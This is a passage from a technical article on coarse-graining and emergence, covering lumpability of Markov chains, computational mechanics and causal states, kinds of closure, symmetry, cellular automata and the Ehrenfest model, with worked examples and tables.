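Suppose a particle moves among three states and an observer can't tell state 1 from state 2. The macrovariable Z is A in states 1 and 2, and B in state 3. The table gives the transition probabilities for two versions of the chain, which differ only in their transitions from state 2.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2, in the even chain | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
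| 2, in the uneven chain | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In the even chain, states 1 and 2 both reach state 3 with probability 0.2. Z therefore goes from A to B with probability 0.2 and from B to A with probability 0.6, whatever it did earlier. The particle goes from 2 to 1 but never from 1 to 2, and this difference between the merged states has no effect on Z.

In the uneven chain, the probabilities of leaving A from states 1 and 2 are 0.2 and 0.4, and the merger fails. A particle that has just arrived from state 3 is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2, so its chance of leaving A at the next step is 0.3. If it is still in A ten steps later, it is very probably in state 1, because it would probably have left from state 2 by then, and its chance of leaving has fallen to 0.21. The probabilities for Z's next value therefore depend on how long the particle has been in A, even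 though the probabilities for the next microstate depend only on the current one.

The same test applies to chains with more states. For every pair of cells, all the states in one must have the same total probability of moving into the other. The two-well chain fails because the particle has probability 0.01 of crossing from state 2 but cannot cross from state 1.

Rosas and colleagues note that most groupings fail this test. Trial and error soon becomes an impractical way to find the ones that pass, because there are 115,975 ways to group ten states and about 5 × 10^13 ways to group twenty.

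### Strong and weak lumpability

A chain that passes the test is strongly lumpable, meaning that its macrovariable Z is Markov with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution. Weak lumpability requires only that Z be Markov for at least one starting distribution.

An example from Rosas and colleagues amounts to tossing a fair coin one step before showing the result. The microstate is the result now showing together with the next one, so it has four possible values, and Z is the result now showing. If the first two tosses are random, Z is a sequence of independent fair flips and is therefore Markov. But "heads now, tails next" is always followed by tails and "heads now, heads next" by heads, even though Z is heads in both. The chain is therefore weakly but not strongly lumpable. The same is true of the first binary digit of x in the doubling map, except that x contains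 all the future flips instead of just the next one.

Entropy gives another way to tell the two kinds apart. For a Markov microstate in a statistical steady state,

H(Z₍t+1₎ | Z₍t₎) ≥ H(Z₍t+1₎ | all past Z) ≥ H(Z₍t+1₎ | X₍t₎)

because each step to the right gives the forecaster at least as much useful information. Under mild conditions on the chain, strong lumpability means that all three quantities are equal, and weak lumpability means that the first two are. The table shows how much uncertainty about the next value of Z remains in the three examples, in bits.

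| Process | Given the present Z | Given all past Z | Given the microstate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chain | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Uneven chain | 0.878 | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Coin tossed one step early | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Causal states

Closure, as opposed to lumpability, lets a forecaster use the macrovariable's whole past. Most of a long past is usually irrelevant, so it helps to know which parts matter. Computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and colleagues began developing in the 1980s, answers this by sorting histories according to what they predict. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

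p(future | history 1) = p(future | history 2)

A process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine) consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving between them and of what one observes at each move. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes it as the unique smallest model of its kind. In such a model, the present causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state.

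A fair coin has one causal state, because no history improves the forecast. An alternating sequence, ABABAB, has two. The repeating sequence AABBAABB has four, because predicting the next letter requires knowing the last two. The entropy of the causal states is the process's statistical complexity, which *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) interprets as the amount of information the process stores. For these three examples it is 0, 1 and 2 bits.

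Causal states are always Markov, even when the observations aren't. They contain exactly the information from the past needed for forecasting, without the redundancy of a list of earlier measurements.

Coarse-graining can make an ε-machine larger, so a badly chosen macrovariable can be harder to model than the full system even though it discards information. In the uneven chain, the full system has three causal states, one for each microstate. Someone who sees only A and B has to count how long the particle has been in A, because the chance of leaving falls a little with every step. Each count is a separate causal state, so there are infinitely many. Rosas and colleagues give a similar example with only two causal states at the microscopic level.

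To compare the two levels, Rosas and colleagues introduce a second machine, the υ-machine (upsilon-machine). It also sorts microscopic histories, but only by what they predict about the future of Z. In the even chain, states 1 and 2 give the same forecasts for Z, so the υ-machine has two states. These match states A and B of Z's own ε-machine.

### Three kinds of closure

The review *Emergence* treats closure as the test of whether a level of description is well defined. Rosas and colleagues distinguish three versions of closure.

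- **Informational closure:** this is the property called simply "closure" so far. In symbols, I(past Z; future Z) = I(past X; future Z) for futures of every length.
- **Causal closure:** the ε-machine of Z and its υ-machine have the same states. Every microscopic difference that matters to the future of Z is then visible in the past of Z.
- **Computational closure:** the causal state of X determines the causal state of Z. If these are E and E′, then E′ = f*(E) for some function f*. It then makes no difference whether one coarse-grains the data and builds a machine from the result, or builds the microscopic machine and coarse-grains that.

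| Process | States of the υ-machine | States of Z's ε-machine | Informational closure | Causal closure | Computational closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chain | 2 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Uneven chain | 3 | infinitely many | no | no | no |
| Coin tossed one step early | 2 | 1 | no | no | yes |

Three theorems explain the pattern. By Theorem 1, informational and causal closure are equivalent. Causal closure requires the states themselves to match, not just the amount of information, but informational closure is enough to guarantee this. Suppose the past of Z predicts its future as well as the microscopic past does. Then the causal states of Z sort microscopic histories without losing anything relevant. The υ-machine is the coarsest sorting with that property, so its states can't be finer than those of the ε-machine. They can't be coarser either, because the ε-machine has no unnecessary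 states.

By Theorem 2, these two kinds of closure imply computational closure if Z depends only on the present microstate. Two histories that give the same forecasts for X also give the same forecasts for any function of X, so the causal state of X determines the state of the υ-machine. Under causal closure, the υ-machine's state is also the causal state of Z.

The converse is false. In the example of the coin tossed one step early, the macroscopic ε-machine has just one state, which is trivially a function of anything, but the microstate would still help predict the next flip.

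The proviso in Theorem 2 also matters. Suppose we toss a biased coin repeatedly, and a lamp switches between on and off each time the coin lands heads. The lamp's state depends on all the earlier tosses. The lamp is informationally closed, because if we can see whether it is on, knowing those tosses doesn't help us predict what it will do next. But the lamp has two causal states and the tosses have only one, so computational closure fails.

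Theorem 3 connects closure to lumpability by applying the lumpability test to the causal states of X instead of to X itself, so X doesn't have to be Markov. Under mild conditions, strongly lumpable groupings of the causal states give informationally closed macrovariables, and weakly lumpable groupings give computationally closed ones. The theorem lets researchers use existing algorithms for finding lumpable groupings, but they first have to estimate the causal states. Rosas and colleagues describe this estimation as the main obstacle to applying the theory to large systems.

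A closed macrovariable needn't be Markov. Suppose a particle cycles through four states in a fixed order, and an observer records the first two as A and the last two as B. The record is then AABBAABB and so on. The current letter isn't enough to predict the next, but the last two letters determine the rest of the record, so knowing the microstate wouldn't improve the prediction.

### What does causal closure say about interventions?

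If Z is causally closed, setting Z is enough to control its future. In the even chain, someone who puts the particle in A doesn't need to control whether it lands in state 1 or state 2. Rosas and colleagues argue that this matters for living things, which can easily warm a glass of water but can't set the momentum of one molecule in it.

This guarantee holds only if X is a complete description of the system. Causal states group histories by the forecasts they give, and a good forecast may depend on something nobody recorded. Suppose X includes a barometer reading and whether it is raining, but not the air pressure. A falling barometer helps predict rain, so different readings belong to different causal states, but pushing the needle down by hand would not make it rain. Rosas and colleagues therefore say that in a partly observed system, causal states are only the best available guess about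 causes.

An alternative is to test interventions directly. Causal abstraction compares the effect of an intervention on the coarse model with the effect of the corresponding intervention on the detailed one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) treats computational mechanics as a special case of causal abstraction, but says that existing methods have practical limitations in complex, random systems.

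### A walk on a modular network

One system can have several closed levels. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a walker on a network of modules. Every pair of nodes is linked, with a strong weight r_w if both nodes are in the same module and a weak weight r_b if they are not. At each step the walker moves with probability q, and its chance of moving to a particular node is proportional to the weight of the link.

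Let the network have n nodes, and let the walker be in a module c that contains |c| of them. The total weight of the links from its node is

φ(c) = r_w(|c| − 1) + r_b(n − |c|)

Its probability of moving to a different module c′ is therefore

q r_b |c′| / φ(c)

and its probability of staying in the same module, either by moving within it or by not moving at all, is

1 − q + q r_w(|c| − 1) / φ(c)

Neither formula depends on which node of the module the walker is at, so the module label passes the test for strong lumpability.

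For example, if two modules have 10 nodes each and three have 20 each, with r_w = 1, r_b = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the total weight φ is 9.7 for a node in a small module and 19.6 for a node in a large one.

| Walker is in | Stays in its module | Moves to another small module | Moves to another large module |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small module | 0.964 | 0.005 | 0.031 |
| A large module | 0.985 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

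The rows are the same for every small module and for every large one. The size of the walker's module is therefore another closed variable. It goes from small to large with probability 0.031 and from large to small with probability 0.005. The network thus has three nested levels: the node, the module and the module's size. One can simulate each exactly without the level below it.

The label is closed because the links are uniform; the weak links between modules only make it slow. If every link had the same weight, a walker in a small module would leave it with probability 0.44 per step, and the label would still be exactly closed. A single extra link from one node to another module would break exact closure, so we shouldn't expect it in a real network, though the label might still be nearly closed.

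Uniformity of this kind can save a lot of computation. Rosas and colleagues describe models of refugee movements in which each simulated person moves between locations with probabilities that depend on the locations' attributes. Aid agencies need to know how many people will reach each camp, not who they will be. Under certain conditions these numbers are closed, so one can simulate them directly. The amount of computation then depends mainly on the number of locations instead of the number of people.

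### Symmetry as a source of closure

Rosas shows that symmetry in a system's dynamics is enough to produce closed variables. The symmetries here are changes to the microstate, such as swapping two particles or reflecting a pattern, which form a mathematical group: one can combine them and undo them. A Markov process respects a change g if

p(g·x′ | g·x) = p(x′ | x)

so that applying g to both the starting state and the final state leaves the probability of the transition the same. The orbit of a microstate is the set of all the microstates that the symmetries can turn it into. Rosas proves that the variable that records only the current orbit is informationally closed.

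If two microstates, x and g·x, are in the same orbit, every transition from x to another orbit has a counterpart from g·x to that orbit with the same probability. The total probability of moving to that orbit is therefore the same from x and g·x, as lumpability requires.

The two-well chain is symmetric under reflection, which swaps state 1 with state 4 and state 2 with state 3. The orbits of this symmetry are the outer pair and the inner pair. The particle moves inward from either outer state with probability 0.4, and outward from either inner state with the same probability, so "outer or inner" is exactly closed. But it is one of the chain's fast modes, and its current value provides only 0.03 bits about its next value. Choosing a variable by closure alone would favor it over the more useful well label, which isn't exactly closed but provides 0.95 bits about its own next value.

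Larger sets of symmetries produce hierarchies of closed variables. Grouping together states related by only some of the symmetries gives smaller orbits and a more detailed variable, which is still closed. In the Ehrenfest model, identical particles hop between two chambers. Swapping particles is a symmetry, and each orbit contains all the states with the same number of particles in each chamber.

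Symmetry can also help an observer who has only noisy measurements. An observer of 40 two-state particles would need a probability for each of 2^40 microstates, and Rosas estimates that a supercomputer would take about 14 days to update them all once. The number of particles in one chamber has only 41 possible values, and if the measurements respect the same symmetry, the observer can update the probabilities of those values directly. The result can be less accurate because the observer discards the measurements of individual particles.

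Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary. In the even chain, swapping states 1 and 2 isn't a symmetry, since the particle stays in state 1 with probability 0.8 and in state 2 with probability 0.5, but merging them still gives a closed description. Rosas also points out that the cells of any grouping are the orbits of some group, the one that shuffles the microstates within each cell, so finding such a group doesn't establish closure unless the dynamics respect it. The symmetry result is most useful when a symmetry is visible in the equations before they are solved.

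### The Hopfield-network test

Rosas tested the idea on a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Each neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1) and influences all the others. The connections store certain patterns, and a network that starts near one of them tends to settle into it.

In the basic version, the strength of the connection between two neurons depends on how often they agree across the stored patterns. Let qμⱼ be the value of neuron j in pattern μ, and let xⱼ be its present value. The overlap of the network's state with the pattern is

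Zμ = (1/n) Σⱼ qμⱼ xⱼ

This is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for the exact opposite and about 0 for an unrelated pattern. The total input to neuron i then works out as

Σμ qμᵢ Zμ

A neuron's input determines the probability that it will be on at the next step. The overlaps are therefore enough to calculate this probability for every neuron, and so the probabilities of the next overlaps. With 400 neurons and 24 patterns, 24 overlaps can replace the 400 neuron states.

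The test used a grid of 20 × 20 neurons, which stored the letters G, J and R in all eight orientations that rotations and reflections produce. It used a modified learning rule because the patterns overlap. Rotating or reflecting the whole grid turns each stored pattern into another stored pattern, so both operations are symmetries of the dynamics. Ignoring both leaves a variable that records how closely the state resembles each letter, whatever its orientation. Ignoring only rotation leaves a variable that also records whether the letter is mirror-reversed.

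Rosas measured how well each of these variables predicted its own value 250 steps later. As a control, he did the same for randomly chosen coarse-grainings with the same number of values. The variables based on symmetry did substantially better.

This test is fairly easy to pass, since few people would expect a random grouping of microstates to predict anything. It also measures how well the variables predict their own future rather than closure. Testing closure would require comparing their forecasts with forecasts from all 400 neurons. The calculation above is stronger evidence for closure, and the simulation shows that the closed variables also carry useful information in this case.

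### A search through 256 cellular automata

Symmetry helps only when a system has some, so we also need to know how common closed variables are in systems that nobody designed to have them. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for them in the elementary cellular automata, in which each cell is 0 or 1 and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

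Some of these rules produce patterns that look random. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many of them are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no substantially faster way to find the state after a million steps than to run all million. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether such an automaton could still be predictable at a coarser level. Their method has four steps:

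1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Run the rule for N steps from every possible arrangement of three neighbouring blocks, and record what happens to the middle one.
3. Choose a projection, which replaces each possible block with a single symbol.
4. Check whether the symbols of the three blocks always determine the new symbol of the middle one. If they do, the symbols form a cellular automaton with a rule of its own.

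The last step is a deterministic version of the lumpability test, which they required to hold exactly. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every projection onto two symbols (65,534 projections for blocks of four). Larger blocks have far too many projections to try, so they began by merging two of the possible blocks and then made whatever further mergers the test required.

They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants made by swapping left with right or 0 with 1. They suspected that more computing power would let them coarse-grain these too. In the longer paper *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that almost all cellular automata have a coarse-grained version at a large enough scale.

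The cellular automaton rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but grouping its cells into blocks of three turns it into rule 128, which is very simple. Each block becomes 1 if all three cells are 1, and 0 otherwise.

This works because under rule 146 a cell becomes 1 only if its neighbourhood is 001, 100 or 111. Three ones in a row can therefore come only from five in a row. Those five need seven a step earlier, and the seven need nine. A block is therefore solid after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were solid at the start, which is exactly rule 128. It doesn't matter what the other blocks contained.

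The coarse description is exact, but the solid blocks it tracks soon become rare. From a random start, one block in 8 is solid. After three steps, one in 512 is solid, and after six, one in 32,768 is. Rule 128 correctly predicts that the solid regions will shrink away, but it doesn't describe the complicated pattern that remains.

Rule 184 gives a more useful result. It can model a one-lane road, where each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Replacing each pair of cells with the number of cars in it (zero, one or two) gives a closed description that shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Under rule 150, which conserves the parity of the whole row, the parities of neighbouring pairs also follow rule 150.

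Other successes are trivial. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so it is as unpredictable as an automaton can be, but with blocks of five cells it can be coarse-grained to rule 0, which sets every cell to 0 in one step. The projection replaces the block 01010 with 1 and every other block with 0. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so the coarse description is always 0 after the initial state. Without a projection like this, rule 110 was much harder to simplify. With blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate only 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks, or 28%.

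The 240 successes thus include very different cases. They show that exact closure is common if any projection is allowed, but not that most automata have a useful closed description.

### Two ways of losing detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that a coarse-graining can discard. One kind is a difference between blocks that disappears over time. Under rule 146, certain pairs of six-cell blocks lead to the same long-term behaviour, so merging them loses nothing that matters later. The coarse automaton is then about as complicated as the original, with 62 symbols here instead of 64.

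In other cases the difference never disappears, but the projection leaves it out. Under rule 146, changing one cell in a mixed block can alter the pattern over an ever wider region. These changes never create or destroy a solid block, so the coarse description stays the same. Only this kind of information loss can turn a complicated rule into a simple one.

They compare this to a chaotic system with two strange attractors, regions of state space that trajectories approach and then wander around unpredictably. A variable that records which attractor the system is on can be perfectly predictable, even though no measurement would let us predict the path around it. If the system had two regular cycles instead, small differences between nearby starting points could fade.

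They call the two kinds of detail irrelevant and relevant, but in a different sense from the one used in renormalization. Here a detail is relevant if it affects the microscopic future. They also note that such a detail is redundant only to someone who has already chosen a coarse description that omits it.

### Closures that mean little

The trivial reduction of rule 110 is one of several ways to get closure for nothing. Constants and fresh coin tosses, described earlier, are others. If the microstate consists of a complicated process and an unrelated series of coin flips, the flips count as a closed level. There are two further cases:

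- Copies are closed if the original is. If one part of a system mirrors another, a search will report two levels where there is really one.
- An independent part is closed however little it has to do with the rest. Israeli and Goldenfeld imagine an automaton that runs rules 110 and 128 side by side, and ignoring the first leaves a simple description of the second.

This problem is practical as well as philosophical. According to Rosas and colleagues, algorithms searching for lumpable groupings can get stuck on ones that behave like noise, and researchers have had to adjust the search to avoid them.

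Their own remedy is to compare ε-machines instead of variables. A constant and a series of coin flips both have one-state machines, so they count as the same trivial computation. Two copies have identical machines, so they count as one level. The remedy removes empty and duplicate levels, but it doesn't identify which of the others are worth having. "Outer or inner" in the two-well chain has a two-state machine, so it passes even though it predicts almost nothing.

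Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, respond by also requiring the coarse description to improve on the detailed one in some specified respect. One example is predictive efficiency, the information a model provides about the future divided by the information it has to store. This requirement rules out useless closures, but someone has to choose the respect in which the description should improve. Liu and Zhang conclude that no coarse-graining is best for every choice.

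### How close to closed is close enough?

Exact closure is easily broken, so for most real systems we need to measure how far a variable falls short of it. One such measure, the lumping error, comes directly from the lumpability test. *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (2024) defines it as the difference between two merged states in their total probability of moving to a given cell, and calls a chain approximately lumpable if no such difference exceeds a chosen tolerance. The largest lumping error is 0.2 in the uneven chain and 0.01 in the two-well chain.

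Liu and Zhang define a closure defect, which applies to any approximate law for the macrovariable. It compares two routes to a forecast:

1. Let the microstate evolve, and then coarse-grain the result.
2. Coarse-grain first, and then apply the approximate law.

The defect is the largest distance between the two results over all the microstates considered. For the well label, the particle crosses with probability 0.005 per step under the approximate law. The true probability is either 0 or 0.01, depending on the microstate, so the defect is 0.005.

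A small error in each step can build up, at worst in proportion to the number of steps, which would allow an error of 0.5 after 100 steps. In the two-well chain, the error in the probability of being in a given well never exceeds about 0.006, because the particle's current state soon depends very little on where in the well it started. But general error bounds have to allow for worse cases. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) studies chains that, like this one, consist of nearly separate parts with rare transitions between them, and finds that the rarity of those transitions isn't enough to improve on a general bound.

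One can also measure the shortfall in bits, as the extra information that the microstate provides about the next value of Z when the past of Z is already known:

I(X₍t₎; Z₍t+1₎ | past Z)

This measure averages over all the steps, so it can differ sharply from one based on the worst case. The table illustrates this by comparing the well label with the alarm from the beginning of this article, which sounds whenever x in the doubling map is below 2^-20. The worst-case calculation assumes a forecaster who always gives the alarm a probability equal to its average rate.

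| Shortfall from closure | Well label | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Worst error in the forecast probability for the next step | 0.005 | nearly 1 |
| Average extra information from the microstate, per step | 0.005 bits | 0.00001 bits |

On average, the alarm appears to be hundreds of times closer to closure than the well label, even though the alarm's worst error is about 200 times larger than the label's.

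## Do the criteria pick the same variables?

The criteria can pick different variables even in a model simple enough to solve by hand. Tatjana and Paul Ehrenfest introduced one such model in 1907 to study the second law of thermodynamics, according to *A non-local Random Walk on the Hypercube* (2015). A gas of n molecules occupies two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. The model leaves out speeds, collisions and positions within a chamber.

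A microstate lists which chamber each molecule is in. With 40 molecules there are 2^40 microstates, or about a trillion. Most people would choose the imbalance as the macrovariable, which is the number of molecules on the left minus the number on the right. It carries the same information as the number on the left, here called the total count.

### Decay rates

Let xᵢ be +1 if molecule i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. For any set of m molecules, let χ be the product of their values. For two molecules, χ is +1 if they are in the same chamber and −1 if they aren't.

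A step picks a molecule from the set with probability m/n and moves it with probability q. That reverses the sign of χ, and nothing else can change it. The expected value of χ after one step is therefore

(1 − qm/n)χ − (qm/n)χ = (1 − 2qm/n)χ

So each product is an eigenfunction of the dynamics, with eigenvalue 1 − 2qm/n. There are as many products as microstates, so these are all the modes. At q = 1 the formula gives the eigenvalues that *Polynomial Transformations of Jacobi Matrices, Matrix valued Orthogonal polynomials and Random Walks* (2025) lists for the classical version of the model.

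With n = 40 and q = 1/2, the position of a single molecule decays by a factor of 0.975 per step, which gives a decay time of 39.5 steps. The imbalance is the sum of all 40 positions, so it decays at the same rate. For example, an imbalance of 20 has an expected value of 19.5 one step later. Any other weighted sum of the positions decays at this rate too, and no mode except the constant decays more slowly. We therefore can't use decay rate to choose between the imbalance and the position of a single molecule.

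According to the bottleneck theorem, the best strongly compressed predictor is the slowest mode. This doesn't break the tie, because Schmitt and colleagues assume that one mode is slower than all the others, and here 40 independent modes are equally slow. A molecule's position takes one bit to store and provides 0.90 bits about its own next value. The total count provides more information, 2.2 bits, but takes 3.7 bits to store, so it provides less per bit stored.

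Suppose we change the model slightly, so that each step picks molecule 1 half as often as before and the others slightly more often. Molecule 1's position then has a decay time of 79.5 steps, compared with 39 for the others, so the slowest mode is the position of that one molecule, not the imbalance.

### A trillion closed variables

Closure doesn't single out the count either. A product over m molecules changes sign with probability qm/n in every microstate, so it passes the lumpability test. Such products give more than a trillion closed two-valued variables. The number of molecules on the left within any chosen set is also closed. If z of the set's k molecules are on the left, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(k − z)/n, wherever the other molecules are.

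Jacobi and Görnerup (2007) proved an exact link between closure and modes in *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains*. For a chain with a complete set of modes, a grouping into K cells is strongly lumpable if and only if K independent modes are constant within every cell. The constant function is always one of these modes. A grouping into two cells therefore needs just one other mode, which must take exactly two values, as each product does.

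The total count has 41 possible values, so it needs 41 modes. Each mode is the sum of all the products over m molecules, for one value of m from 0 to 40. *Multivariate Krawtchouk polynomials and composition birth and death processes* (2016) describes these sums, which depend only on the count. For m = 2, the sum is half of M² − 40, where M is the imbalance, so M² − 40 decays by a factor of 0.95 per step. The count is closed because it combines the slowest mode with 39 faster ones and a constant.

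If q is 0, no molecule moves, and every grouping of the microstates is closed, as Jacobi and Görnerup point out. Even three motionless molecules have 4,140 closed groupings.

### What relabelling adds

Unlike slowness and closure, the symmetry theorem can single out the total count, because that is the variable that stays the same under every swap of identical molecules. The position of one molecule doesn't qualify, since a swap can change it.

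Rosas also considers swaps within separate groups of molecules, which give a separate count for each group. He compares this to renormalization, because each group becomes a new, larger unit. He calls the total count the coarsest closed level of the model. This is true among the variables that relabelling produces, but the count's parity is coarser and also closed.

The chambers are identical, so exchanging "left" and "right" for one molecule leaves the dynamics unchanged, just as relabelling does. A series of these exchanges can turn any microstate into any other, so only a constant is unchanged by all of them. If the exchanges are made only in pairs, parity is also unchanged. The symmetry theorem therefore leads to the total count only if someone chooses relabelling from the available symmetries.

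There is a physical reason for that choice. Suppose a molecule picked at a step moves with probability 0.6 if it is on the left and 0.4 if it is on the right. The exchanges are then no longer symmetries, and parity is no longer closed, because its chance of changing depends on the count. Relabelling is still a symmetry, so the count is still closed. But if one molecule is sluggish, swapping it with another changes the dynamics, and the count is only approximately closed. In the earlier example, the count's chance of falling differs by only about 0.006 depending on which chamber holds the sluggish molecule.

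### Parity

With 40 molecules, parity is the product of all the positions, so its eigenvalue is 1 − 2q. At q = 1/2 the eigenvalue is zero and parity changes with probability 1/2 at every step, so its present value does not help predict the next.

At q = 1, exactly one molecule moves at every step, so parity alternates between odd and even, with eigenvalue −1. It is perfectly predictable, exactly closed and unaffected by relabelling. It would look conserved to someone who checked only every second step.

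But moving one molecule by hand flips every later value of parity. The same intervention changes the imbalance by 2, and the expected effect shrinks to 0.7 after about 20 steps. Parity is therefore very fragile at q = 1, although it does better than the imbalance on self-prediction.

The table compares the variables for 40 molecules.

| Variable | Decay time at q = 1/2 | Decay time at q = 1 | Closed | Unchanged by relabelling |
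|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | 39.5 steps | 19.5 steps | yes | yes |
| Position of one molecule | 39.5 steps | 19.5 steps | yes | no |
| Imbalance within a chosen set of ten | 39.5 steps | 19.5 steps | yes | no |
| Whether two chosen molecules share a chamber | 19.5 steps | 9.5 steps | yes | no |
| Parity | gone after one step | never decays | yes | yes |
| Which chamber holds more molecules | 39.5 steps in the long run | 19.5 steps in the long run | no | yes |

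The last variable isn't closed, because knowing the exact count would help predict it. A lead of 21 to 19 can disappear in one step, but a lead of 35 to 5 takes at least 15 steps to disappear.

Even a pure mode can fail the lumpability test. The sum x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ decays at the slowest rate. It equals 0 if molecule 3 is on the left and molecules 1 and 2 are on the right, and also if all three are the other way round. From the first arrangement it can go to 2 or −4, and from the second to −2 or 4. The expected next value is 0 in both cases, but the possible values differ. (The sum's last different value reveals which arrangement it is in, so the sum is closed but not Markov.)

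### Where the criteria agree

A conserved quantity is always closed, and it is also a mode with an eigenvalue of exactly 1. But Rosas and colleagues note that a Markov process has a conserved quantity with more than one value only if its states fall into separate regions that it can't move between. In the Ehrenfest model, the gas can reach every microstate if q is above 0, so any conserved quantity has the same value in all of them.

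The two-well chain comes closer to having such regions. If the particle could never cross between the wells, the well label would be conserved, infinitely slow and exactly closed. *A robust spectral method for finding lumpings and meta stable states* (Jacobi, 2008) describes this as the limiting case of a metastable state. When crossings are rare, the label is still slow but only approximately closed. The approximation is good if how the particle entered a well stops affecting its motion long before it leaves.

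The converse fails, because the modes behind a closed variable needn't be slow. Jacobi observes that in large chains these modes' eigenvalues tend to stand out by being far from 0, but not necessarily close to 1. Parity at q = 1 is an extreme example, which a search for eigenvalues near 1 would miss.

A similar theorem in renormalization identifies the most relevant operator with the variable that carries the most information about distant regions. It doesn't apply here because the model has no distances. At equilibrium, whatever the value of q, the molecules' positions are like 40 independent coin tosses, so no group of them carries any information about the rest. Jacobi points out that renormalizing a lattice of spins aims to preserve the equilibrium distribution, whereas lumping aims to preserve the dynamics. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*,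 similarly distinguish scales from levels. Scales are resolutions at which people observe a system, while levels have closed descriptions of their own, so a change of scale doesn't guarantee a new level.

### Ruling out useless answers

Every criterion needs at least one extra condition. For conservation, the obvious one is that the quantity must not have the same value in every state. *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning* (2021) trains a neural network to find a function that varies as little as possible along each trajectory, and the training objective includes a safeguard against constant functions.

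A subtler problem is that conservation is easy to achieve in a small region. Near any state where a smooth system is in motion, a change of coordinates can straighten the trajectories into parallel lines. A system with d variables therefore has d − 1 quantities that stay constant while it stays near that state, even if it is chaotic. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (2026) addresses this by searching for conserved quantities in progressively larger regions and tracking which quantities stop being conserved.

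For closure, Guttenberg and colleagues describe a measure meant to exclude constants and noise:

I(X₍t₎; Z₍t+1₎) − I(X₍t₎; Z₍t+1₎ | Z₍t₎)

The first term is the information the microstate gives about the next value of Z, and the second is the part of that information that Z doesn't provide. When Z is a function of the microstate, the difference is the information Z provides about its own next value, a one-step version of predictive information. Parity at q = 1/2 therefore scores zero, because its next value is independent of its current one. A high score doesn't establish closure. In the two-well chain, the well label isn't exactly closed, but it scores far higher than "outer or inner", which is. The measure also needs a limit on the size of Z, because the microstate always gets the highest score. For 40 molecules at q = 1/2, that score is 36.3 bits.

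Slowness alone does not exclude variables that depend on one small part of the system, but the mathematics of voting provides a way to do so. Suppose each molecule is a voter who chooses left or right, and some of the votes then change at random. *Noise stability* measures how well the new election result agrees with the old one. If ρ is the correlation between a voter's old and new votes, then the correlation between the old and new values of a product of m votes is ρ^m. Changing votes in this way has nearly the same effect as waiting in the Ehrenfest model, provided that m is much smaller than n.

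The most stable voting rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter decides the result (*Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics*, 2017). A dictatorship corresponds to the position of one molecule. *Noise stability of functions with low influences* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz, 2008) excludes dictatorships by limiting each voter's influence, the probability that changing that voter's vote would change the result. It proves that if every influence is small and both results are equally likely, no rule can be much more stable than majority voting.

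With 41 molecules, an odd number that prevents ties, each molecule has an influence of about 0.125 on which chamber holds more. A dictator, which depends on only one molecule, gives that molecule an influence of 1, and parity gives every molecule an influence of 1. The limit on influence therefore excludes both dictators and parity, but the majority is less stable than a dictator. When a single molecule's correlation with its starting position has fallen to a half, the majority's correlation with its starting value has fallen to about a third.

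A limit on influence still doesn't require votes to count equally. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) shows that any low-influence rule close to the bound must resemble a weighted majority, in which some votes may count more than others. Relabelling symmetry makes the weights equal. The result also covers only two-valued variables, and the majority isn't closed, so one would still have to add the exact count to get a variable with its own law.

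The same problem arises in simulations of proteins. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) uses a version of TICA to analyse the folding of a protein called α3D. The slowest mode was a rare change in the distance between two neighbouring parts of the chain, which seemed unrelated to folding. Folding was the second-slowest mode. The paper suggests that such a result may mean the simulation was too short or its model of the forces needs checking.

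More data won't help if the unwanted process really is the slowest. In *Deflation reveals dynamical structure in nondominant reaction coordinates*, Husic and Noé (2019) studied another protein simulation in which the slowest mode wasn't folding. They used a technique called deflation to hide that mode from a VAMPnet so the network could model folding instead. A researcher still has to decide which slow process to remove.

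## Does the system or the observer choose the variables?

Even if a researcher has to decide which slow process to remove, Shalizi and Moore think macrovariables can't reflect only what people can measure and want to know. If entropy measured only human ignorance, an ice cube would melt when somebody lost track of its molecules. But physics doesn't fully determine the choice of variables either, since thermodynamics and hydrodynamics use different ones and both work.

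### Refining the observer's variables

Shalizi and Moore argue that the observer chooses the initial variables and the system's dynamics then determines the final ones. Observers begin with variables that they can measure and want to predict. If the history of these variables gives better forecasts than their present values, the observers add more variables. If a distinction makes no difference to any forecast, they drop it. They stop when the variables are Markov and match their own causal states. Shalizi and Moore argue that each initial choice leads to a unique coarsest description of this kind.

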